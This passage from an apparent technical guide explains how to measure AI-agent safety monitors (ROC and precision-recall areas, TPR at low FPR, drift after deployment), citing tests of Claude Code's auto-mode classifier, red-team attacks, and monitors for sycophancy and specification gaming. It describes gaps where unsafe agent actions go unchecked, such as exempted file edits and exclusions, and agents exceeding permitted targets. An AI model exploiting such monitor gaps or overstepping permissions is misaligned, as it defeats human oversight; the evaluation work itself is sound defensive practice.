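The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, whereas the summaries so far describe it at only one. Beam (2023) explains in *Resolving power* that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

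The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an area equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test but excellent at a base rate of 0.1%.

In the previous section's example, the three harmful cases ranked first, third and sixth out of ten. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a harmful and a harmless case, and the harmful case has the higher score in 17 of them, so the ROC area is 17 / 21, or 0.81. Precision is 100%, 67% and 50% at the three harmful cases, and the precision-recall area is the average of these, 0.72.

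### Which area to use when positives are rare

Textbooks and papers commonly recommend the precision-recall area when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, that the FPR can be low despite many false positives if there are enough negatives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area on the same grounds. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that a large improvement in finding the rare class may barely change the ROC area. Beam mentions a more practical reason, that the precision-recall area gives more weight to the highest-ranked cases, which matter most to anyone who can act on only a few.

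McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the advice. Their main theorem writes both areas in terms of the FPR:

ROC area = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

Each average uses one threshold per positive, set at that positive's score. In the ten-case example, the three FPRs are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, which average 0.19, so the ROC area is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, as before.

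The formulas differ in the division by the share of cases flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there lower the precision-recall area more. Suppose the monitor's developers can correct one of its two mistakes, either by moving the harmful case in third place up to second or by moving the one in sixth place up to fifth:

| Ranks of the harmful cases | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
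|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 (original) | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The ROC area rises by the same amount either way, but the precision-recall area rises more than three times as much when the correction is near the top. McDermott and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any pair of neighbouring cases in the wrong order. They conclude that the choice between the areas should depend on which mistakes matter, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area.

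The same paper reports that the precision-recall area can favour some groups over others. If positives are rare enough in one group and its scores are calibrated, the correction that raises the area most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing changes that raised the overall precision-recall area mostly helped the group with the higher base rate, and in one version it made the ranking within the other group worse. Choosing changes by ROC area improved both groups about equally.

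The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the tilt toward the group with the higher base rate grew as the rates diverged. Likewise, if an agent's harmful actions are much more common in coding sessions than in email, choosing a monitor by its area under the precision-recall curve could favor one that improves mainly on code.

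McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers for the usual advice to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when data are imbalanced, and found 424 that gave it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The source most often miscited argues that the curve itself may be more informative for imbalanced data. That is a different claim, because the curve shows an operator the trade-offs at each threshold, while the area averages over all thresholds.

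For comparing models in general, when nobody yet knows the threshold or how harmful each kind of error is, they recommend the ROC area, because there is no reason to value correcting one error over another. For deployment, they recommend the ROC area when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are much more harmful and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

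Their deployment rule is doubtful for an agent's monitor. Each miss in the running example is as bad as 400 false alarms, so under the rule the operator would compare monitors by ROC area. But harmless actions are so common that even the loose setting, the best of the three under that weighting, flags only 5% of them. Most of the ROC area comes from thresholds with a higher FPR, which the operator would probably never use.

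The usual advice is partly right. A high ROC area doesn't show that most of a monitor's flags will be correct, and the precision-recall area does give more weight to the cases a busy team would review. But the ROC area doesn't overstate performance when positives are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes the same point, explaining that the precision-recall area tends to be lower because it measures something else.

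The two areas also disagree less often than the dispute suggests. Beam notes that they always rank two monitors the same way when one monitor's curve is never below the other's. When the curves cross, a small test set may not show which monitor is better, because the precision-recall area is a noisy estimate. In Beam's simulations, the ROC area was generally better at telling similar classifiers apart, and the precision-recall area was better only for strong classifiers and rare outcomes.

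*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when an agent trained by trial and error has entered unfamiliar conditions, ranks detectors by ROC area and reports the precision-recall area as a secondary measure. Its precision-recall areas run from 0.53 to 0.85, but the classes are balanced, so random scores would give about 0.5. As a check, the benchmark also applied the labels from disturbed runs to undisturbed ones, and one detector had an ROC area of 0.675 although there was nothing to detect. Scores that drift upwards during a run can produce this result, so the benchmark compares disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same point in each.

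### TPR at a fixed, low FPR

An operator with a limit on false alarms can compare monitors by their TPR at that limit. *WaveDetect* (2026), which describes a detector of machine-written text, reports TPR at an FPR of 0.1% because a detector can have a high ROC area and still perform poorly at low FPRs.

Two monitors can have the same ROC area but rank harmful actions very differently. In a hypothetical example where both have an area of 0.95, monitor A ranks 90% of harmful actions above every harmless one, and the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Monitor B ranks every harmful action above 90% of harmless ones, but at random among the remaining 10%.

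| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 91% | 100% |
| Precision at an FPR of 0.1% and a base rate of 0.1% | 47% | 1% |

Monitor A is far better for a team that can review a few hundred flags. Monitor B would suit the first stage of a two-stage system like Anthropic's auto mode, because it can clear 90% of harmless actions without missing any harmful ones. The area under the precision-recall curve would also separate them at this base rate (about 0.90 for A and 0.01 for B), but it would understate Monitor B's value as a first stage.

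Real monitors show similar gaps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* evaluates probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One monitor, which combined a probe with features of the text to detect high-stakes requests, had an ROC area of 0.957 but caught 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 5%. Part of the shortfall arose because the threshold was stricter than necessary, giving an FPR of only 0.7% on the test cases.

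The result was much worse for a probe meant to predict whether an agent would obey instructions an attacker had planted. It had an ROC area of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold for a 5% limit. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the ROC area measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while the threshold applied to the highest score among up to ten attempts at a task. According to the paper, 38 cases are also too few for a firm conclusion.

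Improving a classifier's performance at low FPRs can reduce its ROC area. In the same paper, training a probe to predict refusals with an emphasis on low FPRs reduced its ROC area from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% FPR limit, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory and used test data the author had already seen. A version designed for a 5% limit failed, lowering the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

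Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, report both measures for probes trained on very few positives. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and many more negatives. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives changed the results of the five best probes by these amounts on average:

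| Test | Change in ROC area | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −3.1 points |

The gain in ROC area was larger for dishonest answers than for spam emails, but the gain in TPR for dishonest answers was less than half the gain for spam emails. For text messages, one measure rose and the other fell.

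Some researchers fix the TPR instead and report the FPR. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) does this for probes that detect when a language model uses a software tool wrongly. To catch 90% of the errors, probes on models with 70 billion parameters had to flag about 34% of correct calls, and probes on models with around 8 billion had to flag 50% to 60%. Even if one call in ten were wrong, the probes on the larger models would have a precision of only 23%. This measure suits an operator who can't tolerate many misses, but nobody would run most alarm systems at such a threshold.

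Measuring TPR at a low FPR requires many harmless examples. With 1,000 harmless actions in the test set, an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so the two or three highest-scoring harmless actions determine the threshold. Reporting the TPR at several FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, makes the comparison less dependent on those few actions. It also helps readers whose FPR limit differs from the researchers'.

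A good TPR at a fixed FPR also doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen earlier still gives that FPR. The ROC area has the same limitation, because adding the same positive amount to every score leaves the ranking, and so the area, unchanged but pushes more cases over a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that updates to a language model can change a probe's FPR at a fixed threshold while barely changing its ROC area.

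### Precision at a stated base rate

Precision at a stated base rate shows what fraction of flags will be right, which TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't. Comparing monitors by precision can also change which one looks better, as it did for the image detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure*.

*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes rules for detecting intruders who search a company's directory of users and computers. Analysts review only what the rules flag, so precision is the main measure in production. Precision on live alerts was 81%, higher than for about three quarters of the other identity-attack detections then in use. But a rule that flags only the most blatant attacks can have high precision and still miss nearly all the others, so comparisons by precision should include a true positive rate from a separate test where possible.

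### Which summary answers which question

| Question | Summary | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Which monitor ranks cases better when nobody knows the threshold or costs? | ROC area | can hide large differences at low FPRs |
| Which monitor puts the most positives near the top of a ranked list? | precision-recall area | comparable only at the same base rate, and may favour groups with more positives |
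| Which monitor catches most within a limit on false alarms? | TPR at that FPR | needs many labelled negatives |
| How many of the flags will be right? | precision at a stated base rate | says nothing about misses |
| Is one system's misconduct easier to detect than another's? | TPR × TNR or balanced accuracy | report both rates as well |
| Which monitor best balances precision and TPR on one set of cases? | F1 or Matthews correlation | not comparable between base rates |
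| Would reversing every flagged verdict of a two-class classifier help? | accuracy, compared with never flagging | doesn't measure how useful flags are to a reviewer |
| Which monitor and threshold cost least? | total cost of misses and false alarms | needs a base rate and rough costs |

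## Whether measured rates hold once the monitor is in use

A monitor's TPR and FPR often change after deployment. The TPR is an average over the errors in the test, and the FPR is an average over its harmless cases, but real traffic may contain a different mix of each. A change in how common errors are should not by itself change either rate, because neither formula includes the base rate.

### How the mix of cases changes the rates

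Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the errors are blatant, its TPR is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

If only 20% are blatant, it is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

Two teams could test the same monitor on these two collections and report very different TPRs, both of them correct.

The FPR likewise depends on the mix of harmless actions. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 0.5% of routine harmless actions and 5.5% of harmless security work, which makes up a tenth of the harmless traffic. Its FPR is then 1%. If a security team starts using the agent and security work rises to 40% of the harmless traffic, the FPR rises to 2.5%, and precision falls from 7.4% to 3.1%.

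The base rate and the mix can also change together. Developers usually find an agent's blatant errors first, so the errors that remain after an update may be mostly subtle. Suppose they eliminate 75 of the 80 blatant errors in the first mix and none of the subtle ones:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant errors | 80 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Caught | 84 | 13 |
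| Missed | 16 | 12 |
| TPR | 84% | 51% |

The agent makes 75% fewer errors, but the number that get past the monitor falls by only about a quarter. With a constant TPR, as in the earlier calculation for an improved spam filter, there would be 4 misses here instead of 12.

### Published miss rates for auto mode

Anthropic has published several miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode:

| Test set | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
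|---|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before changes to the classifier | not stated | 12% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after the changes | not stated | 7% |

Anthropic reported the first two rates for the same pipeline, and the gap between them is too large to be sampling error alone. The Wilson interval for the leaks is 4.4% to 7.3%, while the one for the real actions starts at about 9%. The main cause of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions was misjudging the user's consent. This is probably less of a problem with leaks, because sending secrets to an unknown address is suspicious almost regardless of what the user asked for.

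The other rates come from later tests, and the classifier may have changed in the meantime. Any difference from the first two rates could reflect the cases tested, the classifier version, or both.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo re-tested the classifier on held-out attacks, which Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The drop from 12% to 7% is for the shared and held-out attacks combined.

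The held-out result is the better evidence, since a developer can reduce misses on known attacks without improving on others. It also shows that the change created some new misses. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 60 of those and about 18 of the 880 that the old one caught. The overall miss rate would fall from 12% to about 7.8%, but that figure alone wouldn't show the 18 new misses.

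Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected the false positive rate. A classifier that blocked more of everything would also miss fewer attacks, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from better distinguishing attacks from other inputs.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, which could be higher or lower. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses in the classifier, which should raise the measured miss rate, but they were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, which could make some of them easier to recognise.

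### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs. The user's general aim was clear, but many requests left some doubt about which jobs or files the agent could touch. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

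| | Unsafe | Safe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| All | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The TPR was 19.0% and the FPR was 19.8%. Precision was 55%, and 56% of all the actions were unsafe, so across the whole test a blocked action was about as likely to be unsafe as any other.

Some of the misses were actions that the classifier never checked, because auto mode exempts file reading and edits inside the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, still describe this exemption in October 2026. Ji and colleagues excluded read-only actions from their count, but 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files. Of these, 51 were unsafe, and all of them went through. The overall TPR is therefore a product of two shares:

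share of unsafe actions that reach the classifier × TPR on those actions = 91/142 × 27/91 = 19.0%

On the 160 actions that the classifier checked, the TPR was 29.7% and the FPR was 31.9%. Many of the misses were edits that the classifier never checked, but its blocks were uninformative even among the actions it did check.

The overall figures are also averages over four kinds of task, and the results for each task look quite different:

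| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting branches of code | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

(The paper gives an FPR of 29.5% for restarting services, but that divides the 13 false positives by all 44 actions instead of the 40 safe ones.)

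Blocks were informative for job cancellations, where 71% of the blocked actions were unsafe, compared with 36% of all actions. The overall TPR is low largely because 84 of the 142 unsafe actions came from deleting stored files, where most of the misses were unchecked edits. The overall FPR is high largely because of service restarts. With more job cancellations and fewer of the other tasks, the same classifier would have looked moderately useful.

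The classifier also blocked more often when the request concerned a high-risk environment, such as live services. Its TPR rose from 12% in low-risk environments to 25% in high-risk ones, and its FPR rose from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues caution that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The simulated environments also kept important records in project files, and agents edited these directly when they couldn't find the usual tool. Unchecked edits may be less common, or less harmful, in ordinary programming. A language model labelled the actions using the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would move the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

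### Differences between kinds of misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests every monitor on the same cases, which makes it easier to compare monitors across kinds of misbehaviour. It contains 3,010 responses in 1,505 pairs, and each pair has one bad and one acceptable response to the same task. Across the 22 language models tested as monitors, overall miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed fewer bad responses tended to raise more false alarms.

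The bad responses fall into three categories. Safety violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In the sycophancy cases, a model that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer after a misleading hint. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how someone measures success. Yang and colleagues give exact rates by category for four monitors, all built on models from 2024 and 2025. With a simple request for a verdict, these were the miss rates and false positive rates:

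| Monitor | Safety violations: miss / FPR | Sycophancy: miss / FPR | Specification gaming: miss / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

Across these four monitors, the miss rate ranges from 1% to 49% on safety violations, from 24% to 49% on sycophancy and from 10% to 38% on specification gaming. Safety violations are the category that GPT-4o-mini misses most often and the other three miss least often.

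The mix of misbehaviour can therefore change which monitor looks better. If 80% of the misbehaviour were safety violations and 20% specification gaming, GPT-4o-mini would miss 43% and Qwen3-14B 19%. With the proportions reversed, GPT-4o-mini would miss 24% and Qwen3-14B 33%. An operator would also have to compare their false positives, which depend on the mix of acceptable responses.

Changing a monitor's instructions can change its rates as much as switching to another model, so rates measured before such a change don't apply after it. When Yang and colleagues asked the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, Gemini-2.5-Flash's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%.

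Retraining a monitor to catch one kind of error can make it miss more of another. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognise safety violations in code, and its miss rate on them fell from 14.8% to 0.3%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 43% to 90%. When they trained it on all the categories together, it still missed 78% of the specification gaming cases. A team that retrains its monitor on recent misses should therefore retest it on the errors it used to catch.

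### What changes after deployment

A new version of the monitored model may make different mistakes, as in the example of blatant and subtle errors. It may also do harmless work in an unfamiliar way and set off more false alarms. Even if the monitor still ranks cases as well as before, its FPR at the old threshold can change, as happened with the probes described in the section on summaries.

A monitor's FPR can change when new users bring different kinds of work. Anthropic measured a 0.4% FPR for auto mode on its own employees' tool calls. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Customers on those plans probably use Claude Code for a different mix of tasks, so the FPR for them could be higher or lower.

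Users can also start giving the agent longer jobs. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to let Claude work for hours without interruption. Longer sessions are more likely to contain at least one wrong block, even if the FPR per action doesn't change.

The operator changes the monitor too, often by adding exclusions, rules that stop it from flagging a known source of false alarms. Suppose the operator excludes everything a certain deployment tool does. This removes 600 of the 999 false positives, but also 8 of the 80 correct flags. Precision rises from 7.4% to 15.3%, while the TPR falls from 80% to 72%. Reviewers who see only the flags will notice the rise in precision but not the fall in TPR.

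Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured how such exclusions accumulated over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions. Security teams have a strong reason to add exclusions. In one security centre that the paper cites, only 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks. But SigmaHQ's maintainers rarely remove exclusions once they are added. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

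The earlier *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) was more reassuring, finding that when maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within about five days. That figure covers only changes that were reversed, so it leaves out most exclusions.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last so long because people usually review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exclusion removes those alerts. The maintainers also didn't seem to prioritize the exclusions that mattered most. Of the 71 exclusions that applied to the only rule covering an attack technique, 63 were still in place, about the same proportion as for other exclusions.

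The ratio is less certain than the general pattern. The study used a program to find the exclusions, and one researcher checked it by labelling 120 revisions. The program's estimated precision was 82.8% and its recall 91.1%, which imply about 1,490 real additions instead of 1,642. If the count of withdrawals is right, the ratio of additions to withdrawals would be 4.9 to 1. The rules also serve many organisations, so a company that tunes a monitor for its own staff might add and remove exclusions at different rates.

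### A routine for measuring again

An operator can repeat four measurements every week or month, using the same sampling method and labelling instructions each time:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions flagged | a sudden change in the traffic or the monitor | whether the flags are right, or most changes in the TPR |
| Labels on a random sample of flags | precision and, when errors are rare, the FPR | errors that the monitor missed |
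| Labels on a random sample of unflagged actions | kinds of error that the monitor misses | small changes in the miss rate |
| Re-test on held-out positives | changes in the monitor's ability to catch those errors | new kinds of error, or changes in the FPR |

The share of actions flagged takes no extra work to track, and a large rise in the FPR quickly increases it. If the running monitor's FPR rose from 1% to 2.5%, the number of flags per 100,000 actions would rise from 1,079 to about 2,580. But if its TPR dropped from 80% to 40%, the number would fall only to 1,039. Chance alone often causes differences of that size between periods, so the operator would probably not notice the drop.

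A steady share of flags is also poor evidence that a monitor is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block by auto mode, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But with an FPR of 0.4% and about 26 checked actions per session, wrong blocks alone would produce that figure if they were independent.

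With 200 labelled flags per period, a fall in precision from 7.4% to 3.1% would be barely distinguishable from chance, so a team should look at several periods before concluding that precision has changed.

The sample of unflagged actions should include actions that never reach the monitor, such as auto mode's unchecked file edits, and actions that an exclusion has silenced. If the monitor still scores those silenced actions, the team can label a few of the highest-scoring ones each period to see what each exclusion is hiding. The team will usually have to combine several periods to estimate the TPR from these labels, as described in the section on sampling.

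The labelled errors can also show whether the mix of errors is changing, if the team corrects for those the monitor misses. In the first example, the monitor catches 76 blatant errors and 8 subtle ones, so 90% of the errors it catches are blatant, compared with 80% of all errors. Dividing each count by the monitor's TPR for that kind of error gives the true numbers, 76 / 0.95 = 80 and 8 / 0.4 = 20. This works only for kinds of error whose TPR the team has measured, and it can't reveal a kind that the monitor never catches.

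To re-test the monitor, the team keeps a set of known errors that its developers never see, and runs the monitor on them after every change to the model, instructions, threshold or exclusions. Comparing the verdicts on each error before and after the change is much more sensitive than comparing two TPRs. Suppose the monitor caught 160 of 200 held-out errors before a change and 148 after it. If the two tests had used different errors, a drop from 80% to 74% could easily be chance. But if both tests used the same errors, and the monitor newly misses 16 and newly catches only 4, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

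The held-out set becomes outdated as the watched system makes new kinds of error. The team can add misses it finds in the random samples, but it should report the TPR on old and new cases separately. Adding 20 errors that the monitor is known to miss would lower its TPR on the set from 80% to 73%, even if the monitor hadn't changed.
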